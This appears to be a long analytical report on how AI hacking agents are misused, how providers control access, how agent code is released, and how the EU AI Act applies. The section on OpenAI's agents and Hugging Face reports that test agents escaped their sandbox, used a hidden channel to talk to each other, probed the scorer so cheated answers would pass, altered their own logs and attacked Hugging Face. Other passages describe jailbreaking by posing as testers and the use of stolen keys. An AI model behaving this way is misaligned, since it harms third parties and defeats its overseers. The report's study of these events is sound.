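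Most of the banned users wanted help preparing. About 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. Four out of five users had misused Claude Code, but they were no more dangerous on average than people who used the chat window or connected their own software.

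The espionage group received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. Guru and colleagues think it scored higher because its scaffold could carry out one technique after another with little human help. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the ARTEMIS results, but the evidence for it comes largely from this one group. If it is right, a provider that judges requests one at a time will miss the most dangerous users. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to recognise long automated sequences.

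Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic found similar automated attacks among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone activists, and noted that public frameworks such as PentAGI give anyone much the same scaffold. One Chinese-speaking group with about fifty targets included two undergraduates. Anthropic found no hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, though it could only count what it detected.

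Stolen keys are one reason detection is difficult. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and mixed the requests with the owners' normal traffic. In another case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Resellers can also hide who is using a model. One group sold cheap access to "Claude", secretly provided a different model, and stole its customers' real Claude logins.

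Even with perfect detection, a provider would see only what its own customers do. Anthropic wrote about the espionage campaign that "we only have visibility into Claude usage". If an attacker divides the work among Claude, DeepSeek and a model on a private machine, each provider sees only part of it, and no provider has records of the part done on the private machine. Providers can share what they find, and Anthropic says it does so where appropriate, but sharing would have helped little against most ARTEX attackers, who mainly used Chinese models.

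Anthropic also chooses which cases to report. It described the cases in the September report as its most notable ones, not as typical misuse. The number of bans shows how many attackers the company caught, but outsiders cannot estimate how many it missed. The reports are still the best public evidence of how people misuse closed models.

### Who can afford to run an agent

A provider can also affect how people use agents without accusing anyone of misuse. On 3 April 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover outside scaffolds such as OpenClaw. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), people could still use Claude with these programs but would have to pay by usage, through an add-on or an API key.

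The stated reason was capacity. Subscriptions have a flat monthly price, and Cherny said they "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) estimated that an OpenClaw agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of model time at standard prices, while a top subscription cost $200 a month. Few subscribers are likely to have used that much, but even a small number would be expensive to serve.

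Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed scaffold and then acting to "lock out open source". He and the investor Dave Morin had tried to dissuade the company, but only persuaded it to wait a week. Anthropic offered subscribers a credit worth one month's fee, discounts on additional use, and refunds. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* reported that Cherny also contributed code that made OpenClaw cheaper to run with Claude. Steinberger acknowledged that Cherny had helped to reduce the impact.

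Both sides had a commercial interest. Steinberger had joined OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, and Anthropic's own Claude Code stayed within the flat fee. Anthropic also had a technical reason to treat Claude Code and third-party agents differently. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* explains that Anthropic designs its tools to reuse text the model has already processed, so each step takes less computation. But Claude Code can also work for hours, so limited capacity is a clearer reason to limit heavy use than to restrict whose scaffold someone runs.

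Anthropic then changed its mind more than once:

| Date in 2026 | Outside scaffolds on a Claude subscription |
|---|---|
| Until early April | The flat fee covered them in practice |
| From early April | Users had to pay separately for what they used |
| Mid-May | Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, to start on 15 June |
| 15 June | Anthropic paused that plan, and use continued to count against ordinary subscription limits |
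| 7 October | Some plans gained a different credit, for direct access with a key |

The credit announced in May was less generous than it looked. Zed, whose code editor can run Claude Code, told its users that the credit would be $20, $100 or $200 a month, depending on the plan. Subscribers would not pay extra for it, but The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* pointed out that use that had counted against a heavily subsidised subscription would now be charged to the credit at full price.

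The Next Web put the cost of a task at $0.50 to $2, so $20 would buy 10 to 40 tasks a month and $200 would buy 100 to 400. An agent that used $1,000 to $5,000 a day would exhaust the $200 credit in one to five hours. Anyone could still have installed OpenClaw, but Anthropic would largely have decided who could afford to leave it running on Claude. Unlike most hobbyists, a business can claim such a bill as an expense.

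The plan never took effect. Anthropic paused it on the day it was due to start, according to the company's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. *Anthropic hits pause on Claude Agent SDK billing change for now* predicted that the pause would be temporary. The credit Anthropic added in October is more limited in one respect, since it provides $100 a month on the Max plan and $200 on Ultra but nothing on Pro, the cheapest paid plan.

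Anthropic also controls how outside developers connect to its subscriptions. Its *Legal and compliance* bars developers from offering a Claude login in their own products or routing requests through their users' subscriptions, and says Anthropic may enforce this without notice. Users may still sign in to Anthropic's own unmodified program. OpenClaw's June documentation page *Anthropic* describes how OpenClaw can work through that program on the user's machine, and warns that Anthropic can change the billing at any time.

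A price rise would be a poor safety measure. State-sponsored groups can pay it, and thieves using stolen keys leave the bill to someone else, so it would mostly deter honest users with little money. Axios reported that some of these users were looking at models they could run on their own machines. Anthropic can't monitor those models, so its decision about capacity may also have reduced what its safety staff could see.

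Competition limits this power. OpenClaw's documentation lists subscriptions from OpenAI, Qwen, MiniMax and Z.ai as alternatives. When Anthropic announced the May credit, many developers complained and some said they were leaving. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reported that OpenAI was offering new business customers two free months of Codex. That may have contributed to the pause in June. But every provider has to pay for computing power, and OpenAI may stop making such offers once it has the customers.

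### Vetted access for security work

The espionage group got help from Claude by pretending to be security testers. Real testers need the same help, so Anthropic and OpenAI have set up programmes that ask for evidence and then loosen the safeguards for people who provide it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
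|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and building attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and payments between banks | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

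An individual applying for the first level must show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph. Organisations must prove that they exist and describe their security work. The requirements for the second level are much stricter. A testing firm needs a recognised accreditation, recent credit for finding a flaw, or something similar. A small firm without any of these can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. An independent researcher can't get this level, however good their record.

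Anthropic decides on applications, and it reviews those for the top level together with the US government. A foreign electricity company that wants to use Claude for its most sensitive tests therefore depends on the judgement of both Anthropic and the American authorities. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It mentions appeals against its identity checks, but it reviews the appeals itself.

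OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described a similar arrangement in mid-2026. Verified defenders got GPT-5.5 with fewer unnecessary refusals, and a smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for work such as penetration testing. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen computer security in general. The last criterion probably favours large, well-known organisations.

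*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes how OpenAI turned away a security researcher whom Anthropic had accepted immediately. OpenAI's support staff replied that they couldn't give a reason or override the result, and that verification "does not support retries or appeals". The researcher suspected a software fault because the page had instructions to try again, and support later agreed to keep looking into it. A single complaint doesn't show how often this happens. A wrongly rejected applicant needs at least a reason and a review by someone else, and OpenAI at first offered neither in this case.

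Approved users can't pass their access on. OpenAI forbids them from building it into products for outside customers. Anthropic allows some approved services, but it doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers can give the model instructions directly. Someone who publishes a hacking scaffold therefore can't include vetted access to Claude or GPT, and each user has to apply separately. This is a sensible way to let people share code freely while restricting the most dangerous combination of code and model, but it has no effect on scaffolds that run on open-weight models.

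The programmes also address stolen keys. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days. Under this rule, the thieves who used one customer's key for three weeks would have had to steal a new one at least twice. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept these keys for Defense Access. The two higher levels already require users to sign in by other means.

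### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could hack. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, though no person had told them to.

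OpenAI hired two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what had happened. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported their findings that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack over six days.

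A test of hacking ability turned into a real attack because the agents were trying to get a good score. OpenAI (2026) at first said the agents were trying to get the test answers. METR and Redwood concluded that they could already produce answers by cheating, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that it would accept those answers. Some agents also altered records of their own actions.

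Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives most of the dates:

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11 to 13 | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
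| 19 | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI's technical report traced the behaviour behind the attack back to May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws. OpenAI acknowledged that some of those signs could have led to an earlier response.

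The known damage was limited. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that it had found no tampering with its public models. The company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. The agents had also got into four accounts at other online services. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, promised stricter isolation and closer monitoring, and called the incident a "warning shot". Forlini points out that OpenAI's report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

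### The models Hugging Face used to investigate

Hugging Face first detected the break-in through its monitoring system, which uses language models to separate serious warnings from routine ones. The company then needed a model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the attacker had done.

For that second job, Hugging Face tried leading closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

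In 2025 the safeguards failed to stop spies from getting Claude's help by posing as defenders, and in 2026 they kept a real defender from getting help because its evidence looked like an attack. Vetted access is meant to solve this problem, and OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme. But even a decision within two days would be slow for a company under attack, so organisations would need to apply before an attack.

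Even with approval, Hugging Face would have had another reason to use GLM-5.2. The records contained stolen credentials and details of the attack, and running the model on its own machines kept them inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to have a capable model of their own ready in advance. It benefits when people use open models, but the advice makes sense regardless. The company said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

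### Would a few laboratories be safer?

The main argument for leaving the most capable agents to a few laboratories is that a laboratory can check who uses its models, monitor what they do and switch them off. It also employs security experts and has a reputation to protect, unlike the anonymous people who run ARTEX.

The July incident weakens the monitoring part of this argument. OpenAI had the records but didn't realise for a week that its agents had broken into another company, and the victim noticed the intrusion first. When a customer runs an agent, the provider can notice what the customer misses, but here OpenAI was the model provider, the deployer and the researchers' employer, so nobody outside it could refuse or stop the test. If the Washington Examiner is right that Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents within about a month, OpenAI was not unusually careless.

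OpenAI was, however, able to deactivate the prototype, which nobody could have done if its weights had been public. OpenAI also gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Investigators of the ARTEX attacks had no comparable records and can't even say how many of ARTEX's operators were criminals.

Fewer deployers would very probably mean fewer deliberate attacks, because criminals and spies would have access to fewer agents. The effect on accidents is less certain. Laboratories have stronger models than anyone else, sometimes test them without the usual safeguards, and can run hundreds of agents at once, so one mistake can do unusually great damage. Keeping the best models in a few places also makes them worth stealing. According to Anthropic's September report, one criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days trying to reach an unreleased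 Claude model, but never reached it.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concluded that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". The incident supports him on secrecy, but it is much weaker evidence for making the most capable models widely available. Publishing OpenAI's prototype would have given a powerful tool both to defenders and to everyone who used ARTEX.

A better response to the incident is to let outsiders examine how laboratories run their own agents, and to do so before something goes wrong. METR and Redwood showed how useful outside scrutiny can be when they corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked. But OpenAI asked them to investigate only after the attack, and their assignment covered 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour had begun in May.

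## Publishing or withholding agent code: three decisions and the proposed norms

A developer can publish an agent's code, keep it private or share it with selected people. In 2024 university researchers withheld part of a hacking agent. In 2025 the US government required seven teams to publish their agents, and in 2026 Anthropic tried to recover code it had published by accident.

### A hacking agent without its prompt

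Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign tested whether a language model could break into real software on its own. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, they collected 15 publicly known flaws in open-source programs and rebuilt the vulnerable versions in isolated test systems. Attackers value such flaws because many users install the fixes late.

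The agent was a ReAct loop from the LangChain toolkit, with a web browser, web search, a command line, a file editor and a tool for running code. It took 91 lines of code, including those for debugging. The prompt had 1,056 tokens, probably around 800 words, and encouraged the model to be creative, try different approaches and not give up.

With the public description of each flaw, the GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts, and 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. Nine other models and two standard scanning programs exploited none, though the scanners couldn't run on some of the targets. Without the descriptions, the GPT-4 agent exploited only one. A successful attack cost about $8.80 in model fees, compared with the researchers' estimate of $25 for a human expert.

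Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, disputed the conclusion and pointed out that the set of flaws was small and mostly of types common in web software. The agent could also search the web, so it may sometimes have found an attack that someone had already published.

The researchers told OpenAI about their findings before publication, and OpenAI asked them not to release the prompt publicly. They agreed, but offered to send it to people who asked. The paper still lists the agent's tools, names the public toolkit and summarises the advice in the prompt. A programmer who wanted a similar agent would have had to write a page or two of text. Withholding the prompt could have stopped only people who couldn't write that text, and they would probably have struggled to set up the rest of the agent too.

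### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American military's research agency, made the opposite decision. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, asked teams to build agents that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. According to Openwall (2024), teams had to agree to release their systems under an approved open-source licence if they wanted to compete in the final or accept prize money.

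DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the agency's reasons for publication: current methods of finding and repairing flaws are slow and expensive, too few people can do the work, and attackers already use AI to work faster. Publication would make the new tools available to defenders immediately.

The systems differed a lot in design, but most of them worked roughly like this:

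1. The system receives a program's source code, sometimes with a recent change to examine.
2. It looks for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding the program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Most systems also have language models read the code and pick out suspicious places.
3. It produces an input that makes the program crash or misbehave, which proves that the flaw is real.
4. It writes a repair, rebuilds the program, and checks that the input no longer causes trouble and that the program still does its job.

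The scoring favoured repair. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that a proof earned up to 2 points and a repair up to 6, with less for slow answers and a penalty for many wrong ones. This emphasis makes sense because a tool that only finds flaws can burden the people who maintain the software. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their reward scheme after AI-written reports overwhelmed them. The systems could still help an attacker, who could stop after the third step, but turning an input that crashes a program into an attack that takes control of it would require more work.

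Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 for computing power and $50,000 for model use. Together they found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), at an average cost of $152 per task. A year earlier, the semi-finalists had found 37% and repaired 25%. The finalists also found 18 real, unplanted flaws and supplied 11 repairs. Four teams published their systems on the day of the results, and the others published theirs later.

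DARPA then offered up to $1.4 million more to teams that used their systems on important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take part. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. Trail of Bits, which came second, had more success in a project on medical devices with the US health department.

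These results depended less on publication than DARPA's reasons might suggest, because the teams that built the systems found the 83 flaws themselves and could have done so with private code. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all seven published systems more than half a year after the final and found them largely unusable by anyone outside the original teams. The teams had written them for the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer existed. The winning system, ATLANTIS, needed more than 20 rented machines. Three teams had since added a version that runs on a single machine, and a fourth had published instructions for running its system on one.

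Chin and colleagues built a common framework for such systems and moved ATLANTIS onto it. They tried it on eight projects and found ten new flaws, three of them severe. This is the best evidence of what publication made possible, but it isn't evidence of independent use, because one of the researchers, Taesoo Kim, belonged to the team that built ATLANTIS.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic included an internal debugging file in a routine update of Claude Code that led outsiders to the program's complete source code. Jenkins (2026) reports in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* that the source code was 512,000 lines long. Copies spread across GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). A similar mistake had exposed an early version in February 2025, as Nolan reported.

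Anthropic responded with a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that sets out how a copyright owner complains to an internet host and what the host must do. Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that the notice named one copy of the leaked code and nearly 100 forks of it. GitHub applied the notice to a network of about 8,100 connected projects, including many lawful forks of a repository that Anthropic had made public. Anthropic then withdrew the notice for everything except one project and 96 forks, according to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. News reports often misleadingly state that Anthropic asked GitHub to remove all 8,100 or so projects.

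It isn't clear who made the mistake. GitHub promised in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) to leave forks alone unless a notice explicitly included them. Either this notice made a wider claim or GitHub didn't follow its own rule. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the developer Theo lost a fork that held no leaked code and in which he had only proposed a change to a skill. Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the takedown an abuse of the law.

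By the next day, a programmer had used other AI tools to rewrite Claude Code's functions in different programming languages, to keep them available without risking a takedown. The rewrite soon became popular too, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026). Copyright covers a program's text, not what the program does, so a rewrite is harder to remove, though a court might still object to one made directly from leaked code.

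Anthropic seems to have acted mainly to protect its business. The code revealed dozens of apparently finished features that the company hadn't released, such as an assistant that keeps working while the user is away. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal systems might also help skilled attackers get around its safeguards. But the model itself stayed private.

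### The case for withholding

The argument for keeping an agent's code private needs four premises:

1. The code adds real capability to what people can already do.
2. People who would misuse it have no good substitute.
3. Withholding it buys time before something similar becomes public.
4. That time is worth more than the defence, research and competition that withholding costs.

The premises fit together in a simple formula. Suppose publication would add harm *h* and benefit *b* each month, and that other people will publish an equivalent after *T* months. Withholding may also have a one-off cost *c*, such as the lawful projects that disappeared with the Claude Code copies. It is then worthwhile if

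*(h − b) × T > c*

If a good substitute is already public, *T* is zero and withholding achieves nothing. If the benefit of publication is greater than the harm, a longer delay makes things worse. But the formula leaves out the possibility that defenders use the delay to repair their systems. This would reduce the harm even after the code came out, so a delay could be worthwhile even if *b* is greater than *h*.

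**Added capability.** The evidence that the Illinois prompt added capability is weak. Nine of the ten models scored zero with the same sort of scaffold, so most of the capability came from GPT-4. Fang and colleagues didn't test GPT-4 with a plainer prompt, so nobody can tell how much of the 87% came from the wording. They did suspect that their agent outperformed another research group's mainly because its prompt was better. DARPA's systems clearly add capability. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the hard part was combining known techniques into a system that runs reliably by itself, and the teams published such systems. The Claude Code leak gave very little to ordinary users, who could already pay to run the program.

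**Substitutes.** LangChain was free in 2024, and the missing prompt was short. By September 2025, a much more complete alternative was also available. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits (2025)* describes an agent that reproduces known flaws. Its developers tested it on 841 flaws and published the code, instructions for running it and the finished attack scripts, far more than Fang and colleagues had held back. Claude Code had close substitutes before the leak, because OpenAI had already published the scaffold of Codex, and Google that of Gemini CLI.

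DARPA's case is different because the seven systems probably had no public equivalent before August 2025. But they are substitutes for one another, so once four teams had published, a fifth would have gained little by withholding its system. Only DARPA, which set the rule for all seven, had a real choice about publication.

**Time.** A competent programmer could probably have replaced the Illinois prompt within days. The rewrite of Claude Code took about a day, but Anthropic and ARTEX's developer both had a harder task than someone who has never released anything, because other people already had their code. Hundreds had copies of ARTEX when its developer removed it. DARPA's systems were public from August 2025, but for more than half a year most people would have found them very hard to run. This longer delay was accidental. It held back small defenders at least as much as attackers, because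 a well-funded hacking group could have rented the machines and rebuilt the missing parts, while a volunteer who maintains a small program could not.

**What the time is worth.** Withholding makes it harder for researchers to check results. Fang and colleagues couldn't properly explain the other group's lower scores because that group hadn't published the details of its agent. They offered to share their own prompt on request, so withholding it hindered checking only a little, but it also brought little benefit. In DARPA's case, publication has so far brought real but modest gains, and the possible harm is hard to measure. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, warned in Cybersecurity Dive's article that such tools could also help attackers. However, none of the seven systems is among the hacking frameworks CISA named in December 2026, though its list only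 gives examples.

Keeping Claude Code's source secret mainly benefits Anthropic, and the public loses some competition and research. ARTEMIS could use modified copies of Codex as its sub-agents because OpenAI had published the code. OpenAI lost little control by publishing it, since its best models stayed closed.

For most scaffolds, the case for withholding fails because a substitute exists or is easy to write. The case is strongest for a hacking agent that is ready to install and works well with cheap open-weight models, and only before the first public release. Its developer could still publish the findings and the method but leave out the finished program. Fang and colleagues did something close to this, but their agent was so simple that withholding it made little difference.

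### What developers disclose about safety

Outsiders can assess an agent much better if its developer publishes the results of safety tests, but few developers do. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They searched public documents and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but got substantive comments on only four agents.

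| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented practice of telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| Published scores on tests of ability | 9 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, and not just on its model | 4 |

The index has eight safety entries for each agent, 240 in total, and 135 of them (56%) were empty. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one.

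An empty entry means only that Staufer and colleagues found no public information about a company's tests. The company may still have run some. The index also covers only general-purpose products that are popular or come from important companies. It therefore leaves out specialised hacking agents, and it doesn't include OpenClaw, which was five weeks old at the time.

Publishing code and publishing safety results are evidently separate decisions. Claude Code had the fullest safety record of the 30 agents, although its source was closed. Seven agents had an open-source scaffold, and two of these, Alibaba's MobileAgent and n8n, were among the four that could act on their own with no documented way to stop them. Open code lets outsiders run their own tests, but someone has to fund that work.

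### The proposed norms

Researchers and companies have proposed several norms for releasing agents. Anyone can fork published code, so a norm is much stronger if it still has some effect on altered copies.

| Norm | Who proposes or promotes it | Can a fork remove it? | Who has adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Tse and colleagues for weights, Staufer and colleagues for agents | No, but the fork may have abilities that nobody reviewed | Three large companies for four agents, and some researchers informally |
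| Staged release to defenders | Tse and colleagues, for weights | Not before release, but one leaked copy ends the stage | Z.ai for GLM-5.3's weights |
| Safe defaults | OpenClaw's maintainers, among others | Yes, often by changing one setting | Auto-GPT, OpenClaw and many commercial agents, to varying degrees |
| Logs and identifiers | Alan Chan and colleagues, Staufer and colleagues | Yes, but it can't forge a signature | Ten of the 30 agents for detailed logs, one for signed requests |
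| Licences that forbid uses | Some developers of open-weight models | Not legally, but a criminal can ignore the terms | Z.ai, for large hosting companies only |
| Rules of code hosts | GitHub | No, but its owner can move to another host | GitHub |

A review before release could follow the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues set out for open models. In practice, authors mostly judge their own work. The team behind ARTEMIS decided that its scaffold would add little risk, although Fang and colleagues did consult an outside party, OpenAI, about their agent. Staufer and colleagues want developers to test the complete agent, because much of its behaviour depends on its tools, memory and permissions. By the end of 2025, only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a safety report covering the complete agent. Reviewers can't anticipate everything that later forks will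 add, but they can at least test the scaffold with the strongest model available.

In a staged release, the developer would give a scaffold to security companies and large software projects some weeks before everyone else. They could run it on their own systems, fix the flaws it found and learn to recognise the traces it leaves. This would have been useful with ARTEX, whose control pages are easy to spot. But this head start lasts only while every recipient keeps the code private, and Anthropic exposed its own code twice in about 14 months. Staging also favours defenders the developer already knows, who are unlikely to include the maintainer of a small program.

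Safe defaults include asking for approval before risky actions, granting few permissions and running the agent in a sandbox. Staufer and colleagues found a documented sandbox or similar isolation for nine of the 30 agents. Coding tools such as Claude Code usually ask before they edit a file or run a command, while browser agents tend to ask only before steps such as payments. Platforms for building business agents often leave the guardrails to the customer. Safe defaults don't stop an attacker, who can delete them, but they help people who install an agent and never open its settings. They are probably the most useful of the six norms for accidents like Summer Yue's deleted inbox.

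Logs record what an agent did, and identifiers show other people which agent they are dealing with. ChatGPT Agent has the most advanced identifier in the index. The agent digitally signs each request it sends to a website, and the site can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. Seven of the 30 agents have a published, stable name and set of internet addresses, which is a weaker form of identification. Six instead present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past systems designed to block bots.

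Someone who forks an agent can delete its logging code and stop it from signing requests, but can't produce a valid signature without the developer's secret key. A website could therefore block agents that don't identify themselves, so anyone who removed the identifier would lose access. Identification is the only one of these norms that gives the user of a fork a practical reason to keep it in place. However, the website must be able to tell an unsigned agent from a person, which is difficult when developers disguise their agents as browsers. Signatures also do little to stop an agent that breaks in, because it bypasses the check.

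Licences that forbid harmful uses conflict with the usual meaning of open source. DARPA required the finalists to use a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which accepts only licences that allow use for any purpose, so they couldn't have banned attacks. If a licence does contain such a ban, it also applies to forks, and the owner can use copyright law against public copies that break it. The Claude Code takedown suggests that this can work quickly but can also easily affect the wrong people. A takedown wouldn't stop an attacker who runs a private copy, because the owner wouldn't know that the copy exists.

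GitHub's rules matter most among code hosts because so many agents are published there. In June 2021, after a month of public discussion, the company changed its policy to explicitly permit dual-use security work (GitHub, *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, 2021). In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), GitHub again explained that researchers study attack code to build tools that detect malware, and that removing that code from public view would take this knowledge away from them.

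Under the current policy, GitHub assumes that people who post such code mean well. It bans the use of its own site in an attack, for example to deliver malware. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict dual-use code to interrupt an attack that uses GitHub this way. It usually does this by requiring people to sign in to see the code, and it removes code only as a last resort. GitHub keeps restrictions temporary where it can and doesn't try to purge every copy. It recommends, but doesn't require, that authors describe the possible harm and give a contact address for complaints. The policy treats npm, GitHub's service for installing packages, as a place for running code and not for research, so a hacking agent might be acceptable as source code but not as a package.

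This policy is probably why the English translation of ARTEX stayed online, since the attackers ran the program on their own servers and GitHub wasn't delivering the attacks. GitHub could still have interpreted its rules more broadly, because people were clearly abusing the code on a large scale. By contrast, it had disabled about 8,100 projects within roughly a day of Anthropic's copyright notice. American law sets out how a host should handle a copyright complaint, but GitHub largely decides for itself what to do about a hacking agent.

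## The EU AI Act and other laws on who may deploy an agent

Few laws specifically address AI agents. Most that apply to them attach duties to something related, such as a large model, a commercial product, a sensitive use or the harm that someone suffers. The European Union's AI Act combines several of these. Its effect depends on who is involved, so it helps to consider three cases: a hobbyist who publishes a scaffold, a firm that uses the scaffold to screen job applicants, and a private user whose agent harms a stranger.

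### How the AI Act divides responsibility

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text. The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as GPT, and AI systems, which combine a model with other components. According to the European Commission, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is, as a whole, an AI system. The rules for models and the rules for systems can therefore both apply to agents, which have no category of their own in the Act.

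The provider of a system is whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market, or into service, under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses it "under its authority". Both have their heaviest duties when a system is high-risk, a category that includes AI for hiring, education, credit and critical infrastructure. For most other systems, they have transparency duties or none.

The amendments postponed the high-risk rules. The timetable below combines the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* with Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

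| From | Rules |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation |
| August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Transparency duties, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring |
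| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

### The hobbyist who publishes a scaffold

Suppose the hobbyist posts the code on GitHub under the MIT licence, asks for no money and includes no model. Whether the Act applies depends on three questions:

- Is the code an AI system? The definition covers a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. A scaffold can't do that until someone connects a model, so by itself it may be only a component. The definition doesn't settle the point.
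- Is the hobbyist a provider? Supplying a system counts as making it available on the market only "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A person who publishes code as a pastime probably isn't doing that. A company that gives code away to win customers probably is.
- Does the open-source exemption apply? Article 2(12) takes AI systems under free and open-source licences out of the Act, unless they are high-risk, involve a practice banned by Article 5 or come under the transparency rules in Article 50.

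The transparency exception to the open-source exemption matters most for agents. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, and to mark generated text, images and sound in a form that machines can detect. An agent that answers its owner's email both interacts with people and generates text. The law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited", and it may cover very few agents. Hobbyists are protected mainly because their activity is not commercial.

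Under the Act's preamble, open-source components also lose their special treatment if the supplier makes money from them, for instance through paid support or a related platform. Conway Research would have trouble claiming this treatment because it published Automaton's code and sells server time to its users.

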